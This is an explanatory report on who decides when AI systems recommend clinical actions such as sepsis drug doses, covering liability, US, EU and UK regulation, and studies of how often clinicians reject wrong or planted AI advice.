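# Who decides when an AI system recommends a clinical action: authority, override and accountability in high-stakes medicine

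## What does it mean for a system to recommend a clinical action?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information, warnings or recommendations about a specific patient. Some of it is old, such as the automatic reading that comes with an electrocardiogram. Newer systems learn from the records of thousands of earlier patients, and some propose a diagnosis or treatment. The clinician can usually reject a recommendation, but it is less clear how much of the decision is still the clinician's and who is accountable if the patient is harmed.

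Suppose a patient in intensive care has sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Her blood pressure is dropping. The team can give her intravenous fluid, a vasopressor (a drug such as noradrenaline that tightens the blood vessels to raise the pressure), or both. A bedside screen shows a proposal for the next hour: fluid at 250 ml/h and noradrenaline at 0.20 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (mcg/kg/min). Before looking at the screen, the physician had settled on 100 ml/h and 0.10 mcg/kg/min.

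He cannot look up which is right, because the best doses for an individual patient remain unknown, as Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe the traditional routine, which is to aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluid until it stops helping, then start a vasopressor. Doctors now doubt that one pressure target suits every patient, and they still disagree about the balance between fluid and vasopressor. Over 40% of patients with septic shock, the stage of sepsis at which fluid alone no longer maintains blood pressure, die in hospital.

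Researchers at Imperial College London trained one such system, the AI Clinician, on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). It takes in 48 items from the electronic record and recommends a band of fluid and vasopressor doses for each four-hour window. It uses reinforcement learning to estimate, from many recorded sequences of conditions, treatments and results, which treatment in a given condition leads to the best final result, in this case survival. Its underlying model, a Markov decision process, uses only the patient's present state, not the history that led to it. Habli and colleagues warn that the AI Clinician could therefore recommend abrupt changes of vasopressor dose that go against usual practice.

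### Accept or replace

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard arrangement. An algorithm takes in electronic data and produces a recommendation, which the clinician weighs together with the examination and the conversation with the patient. The clinician then either accepts the recommendation unchanged or replaces it with their own decision, which is called an override.

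The sepsis case shows why anyone would want that second option. Patients lose fluid through their skin and breath, and electronic records don't capture the loss. Habli and colleagues point out that a system could therefore propose more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much. A doctor may also ignore an extremely abnormal blood result because the sample was probably bad, while the software treats the result as accurate.

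Habli and colleagues also see a dilemma. The system adds little if the physician works out his own plan every time, but his final say is a formality if he accepts the system's plan without doing so. Lawton and colleagues add that the patient's wishes can enter the decision only through the clinician's choice to accept or replace that plan. They would prefer systems that predict the effects of each treatment option and leave the doctor and patient to discuss them, or even systems that join the discussion.

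### From a risk score to an automatic action

A recommendation is only one of the things a system can put on the screen.

| Output | In the sepsis case | What it leaves to the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | A percentage chance of dying in hospital | Deciding whether the number matters, and choosing all treatment |
| Alert | A warning that shock is likely | Deciding whether the warning is real, whether to act, and how |
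| Ranked list | Several fluid and vasopressor plans, lowest predicted mortality first | Choosing from the list or going outside it |
| Single recommendation | 250 ml/h and 0.20 mcg/kg/min | Accepting, adjusting or replacing one plan |
| Automatic action | The pump changes its rate | Noticing, and stepping in soon enough |

A risk score can be accurate without showing which treatment works. A recommendation also implies that this patient will do better on one dose than on another, and old records are a poor guide to whether that is true. Sicker patients get more vasopressor, so the drug is associated with death in the records whether or not it does harm. *Precision medicine in sepsis* (Martin-Loeches and Zhang, 2026) identifies this problem, confounding by indication, as a reason why treatment recommendations need causal evaluation.

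In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied 228 US critical care physicians to test whether doctors reason better when a system prescribes less. Their system finds the 100 most similar four-hour stretches of care in its records, groups them by treatment, and calculates the share of patients in each group who died in hospital. It can then recommend the single treatment with the lowest mortality, list two or three options to consider, or list a few to avoid. The team randomly assigned each physician one of these formats and deliberately chose difficult cases.

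In 56.3% of decisions, physicians who saw the single recommendation picked a treatment that an expert panel had rated optimal, compared with 47.9% with options to consider and 42.9% with options to avoid. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant, and no format differed significantly from working unaided (47.1%). The experiment therefore does not support the idea that a looser format protects judgement, but it does not establish that a firm recommendation helps either. Some physicians complained about getting opposing suggestions with similar confidence.

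The American Medical Association (AMA) has its own way of sorting these outputs. It maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes with which US doctors report and bill for their services, and AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, in wording that the CPT Editorial Panel accepted in May 2026, divides software into three classes:

- **Assistive** software provides clinically relevant data. It derives no score or category and draws no conclusion, and a physician must interpret and report the result.
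- **Augmentative** software derives a new quantity or category, such as an index or a risk score, that contributes to managing the patient. It offers no independent interpretation.
- **Autonomous** software derives such quantities and interprets them by itself, without a physician's involvement at the time. At Level I it recommends a diagnosis or a treatment, and a physician uses judgement to implement or reject it. At Level II an action is on its way and the physician gets a reasonable opportunity to stop it beforehand. At Level III the software starts the action, which continues unless a physician intervenes.

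By this wording, the proposal on the bedside screen is autonomous (Level I), although nothing happens until the physician agrees. Habli and colleagues call the AI Clinician "assistive", and Nagendran and colleagues call its suggestions "semi-autonomous". All three labels fit the same tool. For the question of who decides, it is more useful to call a system autonomous only if its output takes effect without a clinician approving the individual case. Only Levels II and III meet that description.

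The lower boundary, between assistive and augmentative software, is also hard to place. The earlier version of AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) gave a risk assessment from an electrocardiogram as an example of assistive software, while the revised text lists risk scores under augmentative. AMA also leaves "AI" undefined. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a consultant's blog, describes how a review panel could disagree about whether a product needs classifying at all. The classes matter in practice, since AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* counts 43 classified codes, up from one in 2021. However, they determine only what a code is called, and the legal tests for decision support are separate.

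### Authority, accountability and liability

Authority is the recognised power to make the decision that the team carries out. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. In ordinary practice one doctor often seems to hold all three, so they are easy to confuse.

Suppose the physician, who has the authority to decide, accepts the 250 ml/h, the nurse sets the pump, and the patient's lungs fill with fluid. Festor and colleagues note that intensive care physicians normally set a target for blood pressure or urine output, rather than prescribing by the hour, and the nurse adjusts the doses to reach it. When a system recommends an exact dose, whoever approves it makes a decision that used to be the nurse's. The nurse is still at the bedside and may be the first to see that something is wrong. MedPath's *AI Clinician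 XP2 pilot study*, a registry entry for a planned bedside test in four units, covers only doctors and leaves nurses to later studies.

Accountability extends beyond the physician. He owes the family an explanation, but he can explain only part of what happened. Habli and colleagues apply two old philosophical conditions for holding a person responsible, namely that he controlled the action and understood it well enough. The physician controlled the final choice but not how the software weighed the data, which he probably could not have found out. The developers defined success for the software and chose its data, but they never saw this patient. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody in the chain robustly meets both conditions for the system's part in the decision, and that assessments of responsibility should include the developers and safety engineers as well as the clinician.

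In England and Wales, according to Lawton and colleagues, an injured patient's easiest legal claim is against the physician. The hospital may well pay, because an employer answers for an employee's negligence, but the claim still requires a finding that the physician was at fault. To hold the developer liable, the patient would have to prove a defect in the product, which is difficult and expensive. The physician thus becomes a "liability sink", absorbing legal responsibility for a recommendation he had little power to shape, as a heat sink absorbs heat. The patient bears the injury, and had a say in the decision only so far as the physician asked her.

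These arrangements can also change how a clinician treats advice. *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes clinicians who are held responsible for harm both when they follow the system and when they depart from the standard protocol. They are safe following the system only when it agrees with both the protocol and their own opinion, so its advice doesn't change what they do.

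### Four outcomes of advice

A clinician can follow or reject advice, whether it is right or wrong. Judging whether it is right requires a standard, which is hard to establish in sepsis. When Sivaraman and colleagues had five experienced intensive care physicians rate every possible treatment for every case, between one and four treatments per patient shared the top rating.

Given a standard for judging whether advice is right, appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Automation bias is a tendency to accept automated output with too little scrutiny, which can lead to over-reliance. A physician who carefully checks a wrong dose recommendation but mistakenly accepts it has over-relied without showing automation bias.

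*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) names and quantifies the four outcomes. In its experiment, the advice was right in 75% of trials. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of data, with explanations.

| Outcome | Name | Overall advice only | With separate advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and followed | Correct adherence | 67.8% of right advice | 77.4% |
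| Right and rejected | Detrimental override | 32.2% of right advice | 22.6% |
| Wrong and followed | Detrimental adherence | 56.2% of wrong advice | 64.6% |
| Wrong and rejected | Corrective override | 43.8% of wrong advice | 35.4% |

The overall rate of appropriate reliance is 0.75 × 67.8 + 0.25 × 43.8 = 61.8% for the plain display, and 66.9% by the same sum for the fuller one. The fuller display scored higher because participants using it agreed with the advice more often, and the advice was right in three-quarters of trials. They also caught fewer of the errors. Had the advice been right in only a quarter of trials, the same behavior would have given 49.8% for the plain display and 45.9% for the fuller one.

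*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) avoids this problem by defining appropriate reliance more strictly, as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. The fuller display did not improve reliance by that definition. The distinction matters in medicine because following one wrong dose recommendation can do more harm than rejecting several correct ones, yet a single percentage counts both errors equally.

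If the physician had already meant to give 250 ml/h, his agreement with the screen isn't evidence that he relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore starts from the person's first decision. Over-reliance then means giving up a correct decision for wrong advice, not just ending up in agreement with wrong advice.

### How far did the advice move the decision?

Doses are numbers, so a physician can also go part of the way. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) separates the "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their first answer for the advice, from the "weight of advice", which is how far they shift towards it. Festor and colleagues, who staged sepsis cases in a simulated intensive care unit, calculated the shift as:

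influence = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

An influence of 0 means that the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means that he adopted it in full. If the physician in the sepsis case, who began at 100 ml/h and saw advice of 250, ends at 175, the influence on fluid is (175 − 100) ÷ (250 − 100) = 0.5. If he raises noradrenaline from 0.10 to 0.12 when the advice is 0.20, the influence on that drug is 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 0.2, so the two parts of one recommendation can influence him to different degrees.

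The formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the divisor is then zero. When the two are close, a trivial change of dose produces a large score. A physician who reacts against the advice and cuts the fluid to 70 ml/h scores −0.2, and one who overshoots it scores above 1. The score also does not depend on whether the advice was good, so 0.5 could represent a sensible compromise or a move halfway towards a serious mistake.

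It also requires the physician to commit to a dose beforehand, which may affect how they respond to the advice. Nagendran and colleagues avoided this by comparing what 86 intensive care doctors prescribed for the same patients with and without a suggestion. Prescriptions with an AI suggestion differed from the baseline by an average of 90 ml/h of fluid and 0.05 mcg/kg/min of vasopressor. These figures count changes in either direction, so they measure how much prescribing changed but not whether it moved towards the advice.

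Many physicians in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues followed the recommendation in part, choosing a plan one step away from it that often kept its fluid and changed its vasopressor. The physicians chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the single recommendation. Where the advice was poor, the neighbouring plans were optimal much more often than plans further away. The comparison cannot prove that the advice improved the physicians' thinking, because they chose for themselves how far to move, and only seven participants wrote that it had made them think harder about a case. But a simple count of "followed" and "rejected" would have recorded all these adjusted plans as rejections.

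## Who is legally allowed to make the decision?

The physician in the sepsis case can reject the screen's proposal because he is licensed to practise medicine. Most rules about medical software take that authority as given. They govern what a company must do before it sells a system and what it must tell users, but few name the person who has to make the decision.

### When software falls outside US device regulation

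The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can count as one. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision support out of that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
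2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

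The first two criteria are about data. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a "pattern", and software that analyses it is a device. FDA also regards software as a device if it looks for signs of deterioration in hourly heart rate and oxygen readings. The AI Clinician, which uses intensive care records in four-hour windows, would probably count as a device for this reason alone.

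The third criterion requires the recommendation to go to a healthcare professional. FDA counts nurses and respiratory therapists as professionals, as well as physicians, so the exemption does not settle which member of the team decides. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is always a device. The exemption therefore depends on a trained reader who can catch mistakes in the recommendation.

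The fourth criterion covers the information that reader needs. FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended patients, the input data, and how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should also identify missing or corrupted data for the individual patient. Neither complexity nor trade secrecy excuses a developer from explaining the basis of a recommendation. In one of FDA's examples, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies fails the criterion because it doesn't provide the full study reports or show which studies best match the patient. A similar tool for cancer drugs passes because it provides both.

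Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but it counts as a device, and FDA can first require evidence that it is safe and effective. The guidance does not cover what a regulated device must show the clinician. Developers meet the independent-review condition to keep their software outside device regulation, and the condition gives physicians no general right to an explanation at the bedside.

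### What FDA changed in January 2026

Under its 2022 guidance, FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options. Critics complained that this forced developers to invent options when clinical guidelines supported a single best one, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. The revision of 6 January 2026 keeps the general rule that a specific diagnostic or treatment output fails the third criterion. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion. The law has not changed, and FDA could later withdraw the policy.

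Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". A developer would struggle to argue that only one dose qualifies in sepsis, where Sivaraman and colleagues' expert panel gave the top rating to as many as four treatments for one patient. But FDA's examples are fairly generous. One is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, although doctors often have several reasonable antibiotics to choose from. Another offers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The developer largely makes that judgment when designing the software, before any clinician has seen the patient.

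FDA also changed how it treats urgent decisions. It used to exclude time-critical software under the third criterion and now considers urgency under the fourth. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* describes this as more flexible, but the practical difference looks small. FDA still does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. On 29 January the agency reissued the guidance to delete leftover references to time-critical decisions. Its examples show how urgency can move similar software across the line:

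| Outside FDA's active oversight, if the other criteria are met | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |
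| Reads a daily blood panel and suggests several intravenous fluids | Detects sepsis and raises an alarm |

The bedside screen, with its doses for the next hour, belongs in the right-hand column.

FDA draws this line because of automation bias, which it expects to get worse when people are short of time. In the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), a senator asked what evidence the agency had reviewed on automation bias and whether it had any reports of harm to patients. The current guidance cites a 2004 aerospace conference paper to support the point about urgency. The reasoning is plausible, but that paper is thin support for a rule that determines which emergency tools need FDA's attention.

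Mondaq also reports a looser standard of explanation, which requires a summary of the software's general approach to have only enough detail for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) nevertheless concludes that FDA kept its overall approach to single recommendations. FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for revisions of this size.

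FDA has been more consultative about generative AI, which produces new text or images. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use this technology. Patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the proposed framework would grade software by what it does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Software that acts autonomously would generally count as riskier than software that advises on the same treatment. The proposals are not binding, and FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the paper is not even draft guidance and leaves open whether FDA has the legal power to do everything the paper discusses.

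### Decisions that only a licensed professional may make

US states license doctors and discipline them through medical boards. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents those boards, took the position in 2024 that physicians remain responsible for their decisions when they use AI, and should be able to give reasons for following its recommendations. This duty falls on individual physicians, so it does little to stop an organisation from letting software decide without a physician.

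Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, on 28 September 2024. It covers utilisation review, in which an insurer decides whether the treatment a doctor has requested is medically necessary, and so whether to pay for it. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, to deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity.

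Insurers may still use software to help with the review as long as a qualified professional decides medical necessity, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*. The rule for approvals is less clear. The bill has a separate clause on requests that the insurer's own personnel approve, which does not mention a licence. But Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, read the Act as requiring a licensed professional to decide approvals as well as denials. The difference matters to an insurer that wants to automate the easy approvals and send only the doubtful cases to a doctor.

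The Act's title is a little misleading, because the physician who decides isn't necessarily the one treating the patient. The reviewer acts for the insurer, may never meet the patient, and has the power to refuse what the treating doctor wants. State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued in The Almanac's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* (2024) that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's unique medical history. A reviewer who sees only the file has some of the same trouble. Still, the Act requires a competent person to decide, and an insurer cannot satisfy it by showing that its software is accurate. Utah, by contrast, has created an exemption that lets software renew some prescriptions.

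### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides the work between a provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. In the sepsis case the deployer is the hospital. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14*, as consolidated to 27 July 2026, lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

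- (a) Understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. The sepsis team would need to know, for instance, that the system has no data on fluid lost through the skin and breath.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. The clause asks for awareness. It doesn't require proof that the physician can resist the tendency.
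- (c) Interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. A physician who sees 250 ml/h should be able to tell whether the system found that dose clearly better or only marginally better than the alternatives.
- (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The physician uses this power when he keeps to 100 ml/h.
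- (e) Intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This matters little for a screen that only displays advice. It matters a great deal for an automatic pump, because suddenly cutting off noradrenaline could make the patient's blood pressure collapse, so a safe state cannot simply mean switching the pump off.

Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to be a doctor. It refers to "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", and national law on the medical professions still determines who may prescribe. Article 14 also doesn't require a person to approve each recommendation before it takes effect, so a system that acts by itself could satisfy these clauses if people can monitor it and intervene.

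Medical device makers don't yet have to comply with the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, Section A, which include those on medical devices. The duties apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and emergency patient triage, so some hospital systems may face the earlier deadline.

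The duties could still change before then. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the European Commission may limit the AI Act's requirements where a sector's own law already has equivalent rules. Until 2028, a product like the AI Clinician must meet the safety and clinical evidence requirements of the EU's existing medical device law.

### The United Kingdom and the World Health Organization

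The United Kingdom has no equivalent of Article 14 of the EU AI Act. In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software with a medical purpose, and the General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with the help of AI. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing of sensitive data, including health data. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", but the Act does not specify how much scrutiny this requires, so it is unclear whether a physician who approves every proposal within seconds is meaningfully involved.

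The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot bind hospitals or companies, but it has taken a firmer position on who should be in charge. The first of the six principles in its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, is human autonomy, which means that people should remain in control of health care systems and medical decisions. WHO suggested that clinicians should be able to choose whether to use AI for a given decision, and that systems could rank several options instead of giving only one. By contrast, FDA now tolerates single recommendations, at least where it accepts that only one option is appropriate.

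### Time, competence and backing

The legal power to override an AI recommendation is of little use to a physician who has no time to examine it, lacks the knowledge to question it, or expects trouble from an employer for rejecting it. The rules address some of these problems better than others.

FDA pays the most attention to time, but its approach has an odd result. If clinicians have no time to review a recommendation, the software loses its exemption and becomes a device, which FDA may then allow a company to sell for use in those same urgent conditions. FDA's involvement can improve the software, but it doesn't give the physician more time. Exempt software raises a similar problem. In FDA's examples, the developer states that the use is not urgent and that clinicians are "expected to have sufficient time and training". Because the criteria depend on the intended use, the developer doesn't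 have to show that a doctor on a busy night shift has that time.

The California Act requires the reviewer to be able to evaluate the clinical issues in the request. It doesn't set a minimum review time, so a qualified reviewer could still approve many software-drafted denials in an afternoon.

The EU goes furthest in requiring hospitals to support the people who oversee AI. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which covers deployers, a hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them "the necessary support". This gives physicians a better argument for protected time than the FDA criteria do. But the Article's third paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A hospital could train its physicians, confirm in writing that they may reject the AI's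 advice, and still leave one of them to check proposals for twenty patients an hour. It is uncertain whether that would breach the duty of support, because the Article sets no staffing level or minimum review time.

Compliance may also exist only on paper. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, describes companies that point to an organisational chart and assume it proves human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that checklists take little effort but can miss oversight that doesn't work, while experiments that test whether people catch errors take much more effort and have to reflect the setting. For the sepsis system, a checklist could confirm that the screen has a reject button. An experiment would have to show physicians some wrong doses under realistic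 time pressure and count how many they reject.

EU lawmakers set a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which can recognise people at a distance by their faces, for example. Under the fifth paragraph of Article 14, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it, though the paragraph allows exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 does not require separate confirmation for a system that recommends a dose of noradrenaline.

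## Do clinicians reject advice that is wrong?

To test whether clinicians reject wrong advice, researchers plant errors in a system's recommendations and count how many the clinicians miss. The share missed ranges from under a tenth to more than half across studies, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers set up the test.

The early experiments were in medical imaging. Gaube and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under both labels. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*,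 wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Because the AI was simulated, the review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a system's output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (written cases used in place of real patients). They could consult diagnoses from ChatGPT-4o, a large language model (LLM, a model trained on text that can answer clinical questions in prose), or ignore them and use ordinary references.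 Half the physicians got ChatGPT's unmodified advice, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

The researchers meant to use subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify, according to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians in the group assigned flawed advice probably never read the errors.

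Three graders, who did not know which advice each physician had received, scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 11.6 points. Summaries of the trial usually give a loss of 14 points, which is the estimate from a statistical model that adjusts the comparison (14.0 points, 95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

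Both figures understate the effect of a planted error, because three of the six cases had no planted error in either group. If the whole loss came from the other three cases, it was about 23 points per case by the unadjusted averages, or 28 by the adjusted estimate.

The physicians also named the single diagnosis they thought most likely, scoring 90.5% in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. The spread of the scores implies that nearly every answer earned full marks or none. So if all 22 physicians in each group finished all six cases, the error-free group got about 13 of 132 diagnoses wrong and the flawed group about 32. The difference is about 19 extra wrong diagnoses in 66 flawed cases, or 29%. Most of the planted errors did not change the final diagnosis, but 29% is still a lot for errors that a trained doctor should have been able to spot.

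Most of the reasoning score depends on getting the diagnosis right. The plan registered in April 2025, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), gave the top diagnosis at most two points, roughly 9% of the total. The later record, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, gives it up to 18 points, or about 60% if each of the three candidate diagnoses carries one mark for supporting findings and one for opposing findings. Both groups were scored the same way, so the weighting did not create the difference between them. But the 14-point difference mostly reflects wrong final diagnoses and is a weaker measure of how well the physicians weighed the evidence.

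The trial had no untrained group either, so the 20 hours of training may have helped, and physicians might have done worse without it. The results show only that this much training did not fully protect them from being misled by wrong advice.

### Automation bias or just bad information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any inaccurate information affects reasoning in this way. A misleading referral letter or a mistaken colleague could have had the same effect, in which case "automation bias" would be the wrong name for it.

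The trial's design leaves it open to this objection. In its registry text, a larger gap between the groups counts as stronger automation bias. But both groups had advice from ChatGPT, and only the accuracy of that advice differed, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of having advice from ChatGPT. Nobody worked without AI either, so the gap combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of whatever help the correct advice gave.

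A better trial would have five groups. One would diagnose the cases unaided. Two would see the same wrong text, labelled as ChatGPT's in one group and as a consultant's in the other. The other two would see the correct text, labelled in the same two ways. If wrong advice lowered accuracy by 20 points from the unaided level under either label, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. If it lowered accuracy by 20 points under ChatGPT's name but only 10 under the consultant's, half the harm would come from deference to the machine. Comparing the two groups with correct text would show whether physicians give more weight to any advice labelled as ChatGPT's, right or wrong.

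Even that trial should record what the physicians checked, because a wrong answer alone does not show that they checked too little. Equal losses under both labels could also mean that physicians scrutinise advice from machines and colleagues equally badly.

The existing evidence mostly favours the critics. Gaube and colleagues used both labels and found that wrong advice did harm under each. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* summarises older experiments in which physicians were more likely to accept a correct suggested diagnosis than to reject an incorrect one. On the other side, Festor and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI advice influenced the final decision more than human advice did, but greater influence doesn't show that people are worse at catching a machine's mistakes.

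*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides part of the missing comparison. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all difficult cases. In some consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it still produced suggestions, but the physician could not see them.

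When the assistant was wrong and physicians could see its suggestion, their first diagnosis matched the error in 55.8% of cases, after adjustment. When the suggestion was hidden, their first diagnosis still matched the error in 38.8% of cases. Much of what looked like over-reliance was therefore error that physicians would have made alone. Seeing the advice might explain the remaining 17 points, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09).

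This comparison distinguishes following the assistant's error from making the same error independently. It includes no human adviser, so it cannot settle the argument about automation. The assistant also helped overall. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. However, the physicians working alone could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the product.

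How a hospital should respond depends on why doctors accept wrong advice. If they defer to machines in particular, the hospital should change how they think about machines. If they are bad at rejecting plausible errors from any source, a warning about AI will help less, and the hospital needs more accurate advice or an independent check.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

The sepsis experiment by Festor and colleagues looks more encouraging. Each of 38 intensive care physicians assessed six patients in a simulated ward, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The physician prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, saw the AI's doses, and then prescribed again. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop a machine from giving the AI's doses automatically. The researchers asked this because a doctor can disagree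 with a dose without thinking it dangerous.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real system's output. Each physician received four safe ones and two unsafe ones, or 152 safe and 76 unsafe in all. The unsafe recommendations were for extreme overdoses or underdoses. One called for a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already raised blood pressure.

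Physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. The abstract's comparison of 92% with 29% is more flattering because the 92% includes physicians who did not stop an unsafe dose but asked for a senior opinion, whereas the 29% includes only stops. Physicians also asked for senior help after 36% of the safe recommendations, so the comparable figure for safe advice would be between 36% and 65%.

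It is reasonable to give some credit for asking a senior doctor, who would most likely reject the dose. But the senior physicians in the experiment stopped only 83% of unsafe recommendations themselves, and on a night shift the senior may take a while to arrive.

By these percentages, physicians stopped about 63 unsafe recommendations and 44 safe ones, so roughly two in five of the recommendations they stopped were safe. Some of those decisions may have been sensible, because nobody knows the best dose. Still, the unsafe cases alone are not enough to judge a physician's performance, because someone who stopped nearly every recommendation would do very well on them.

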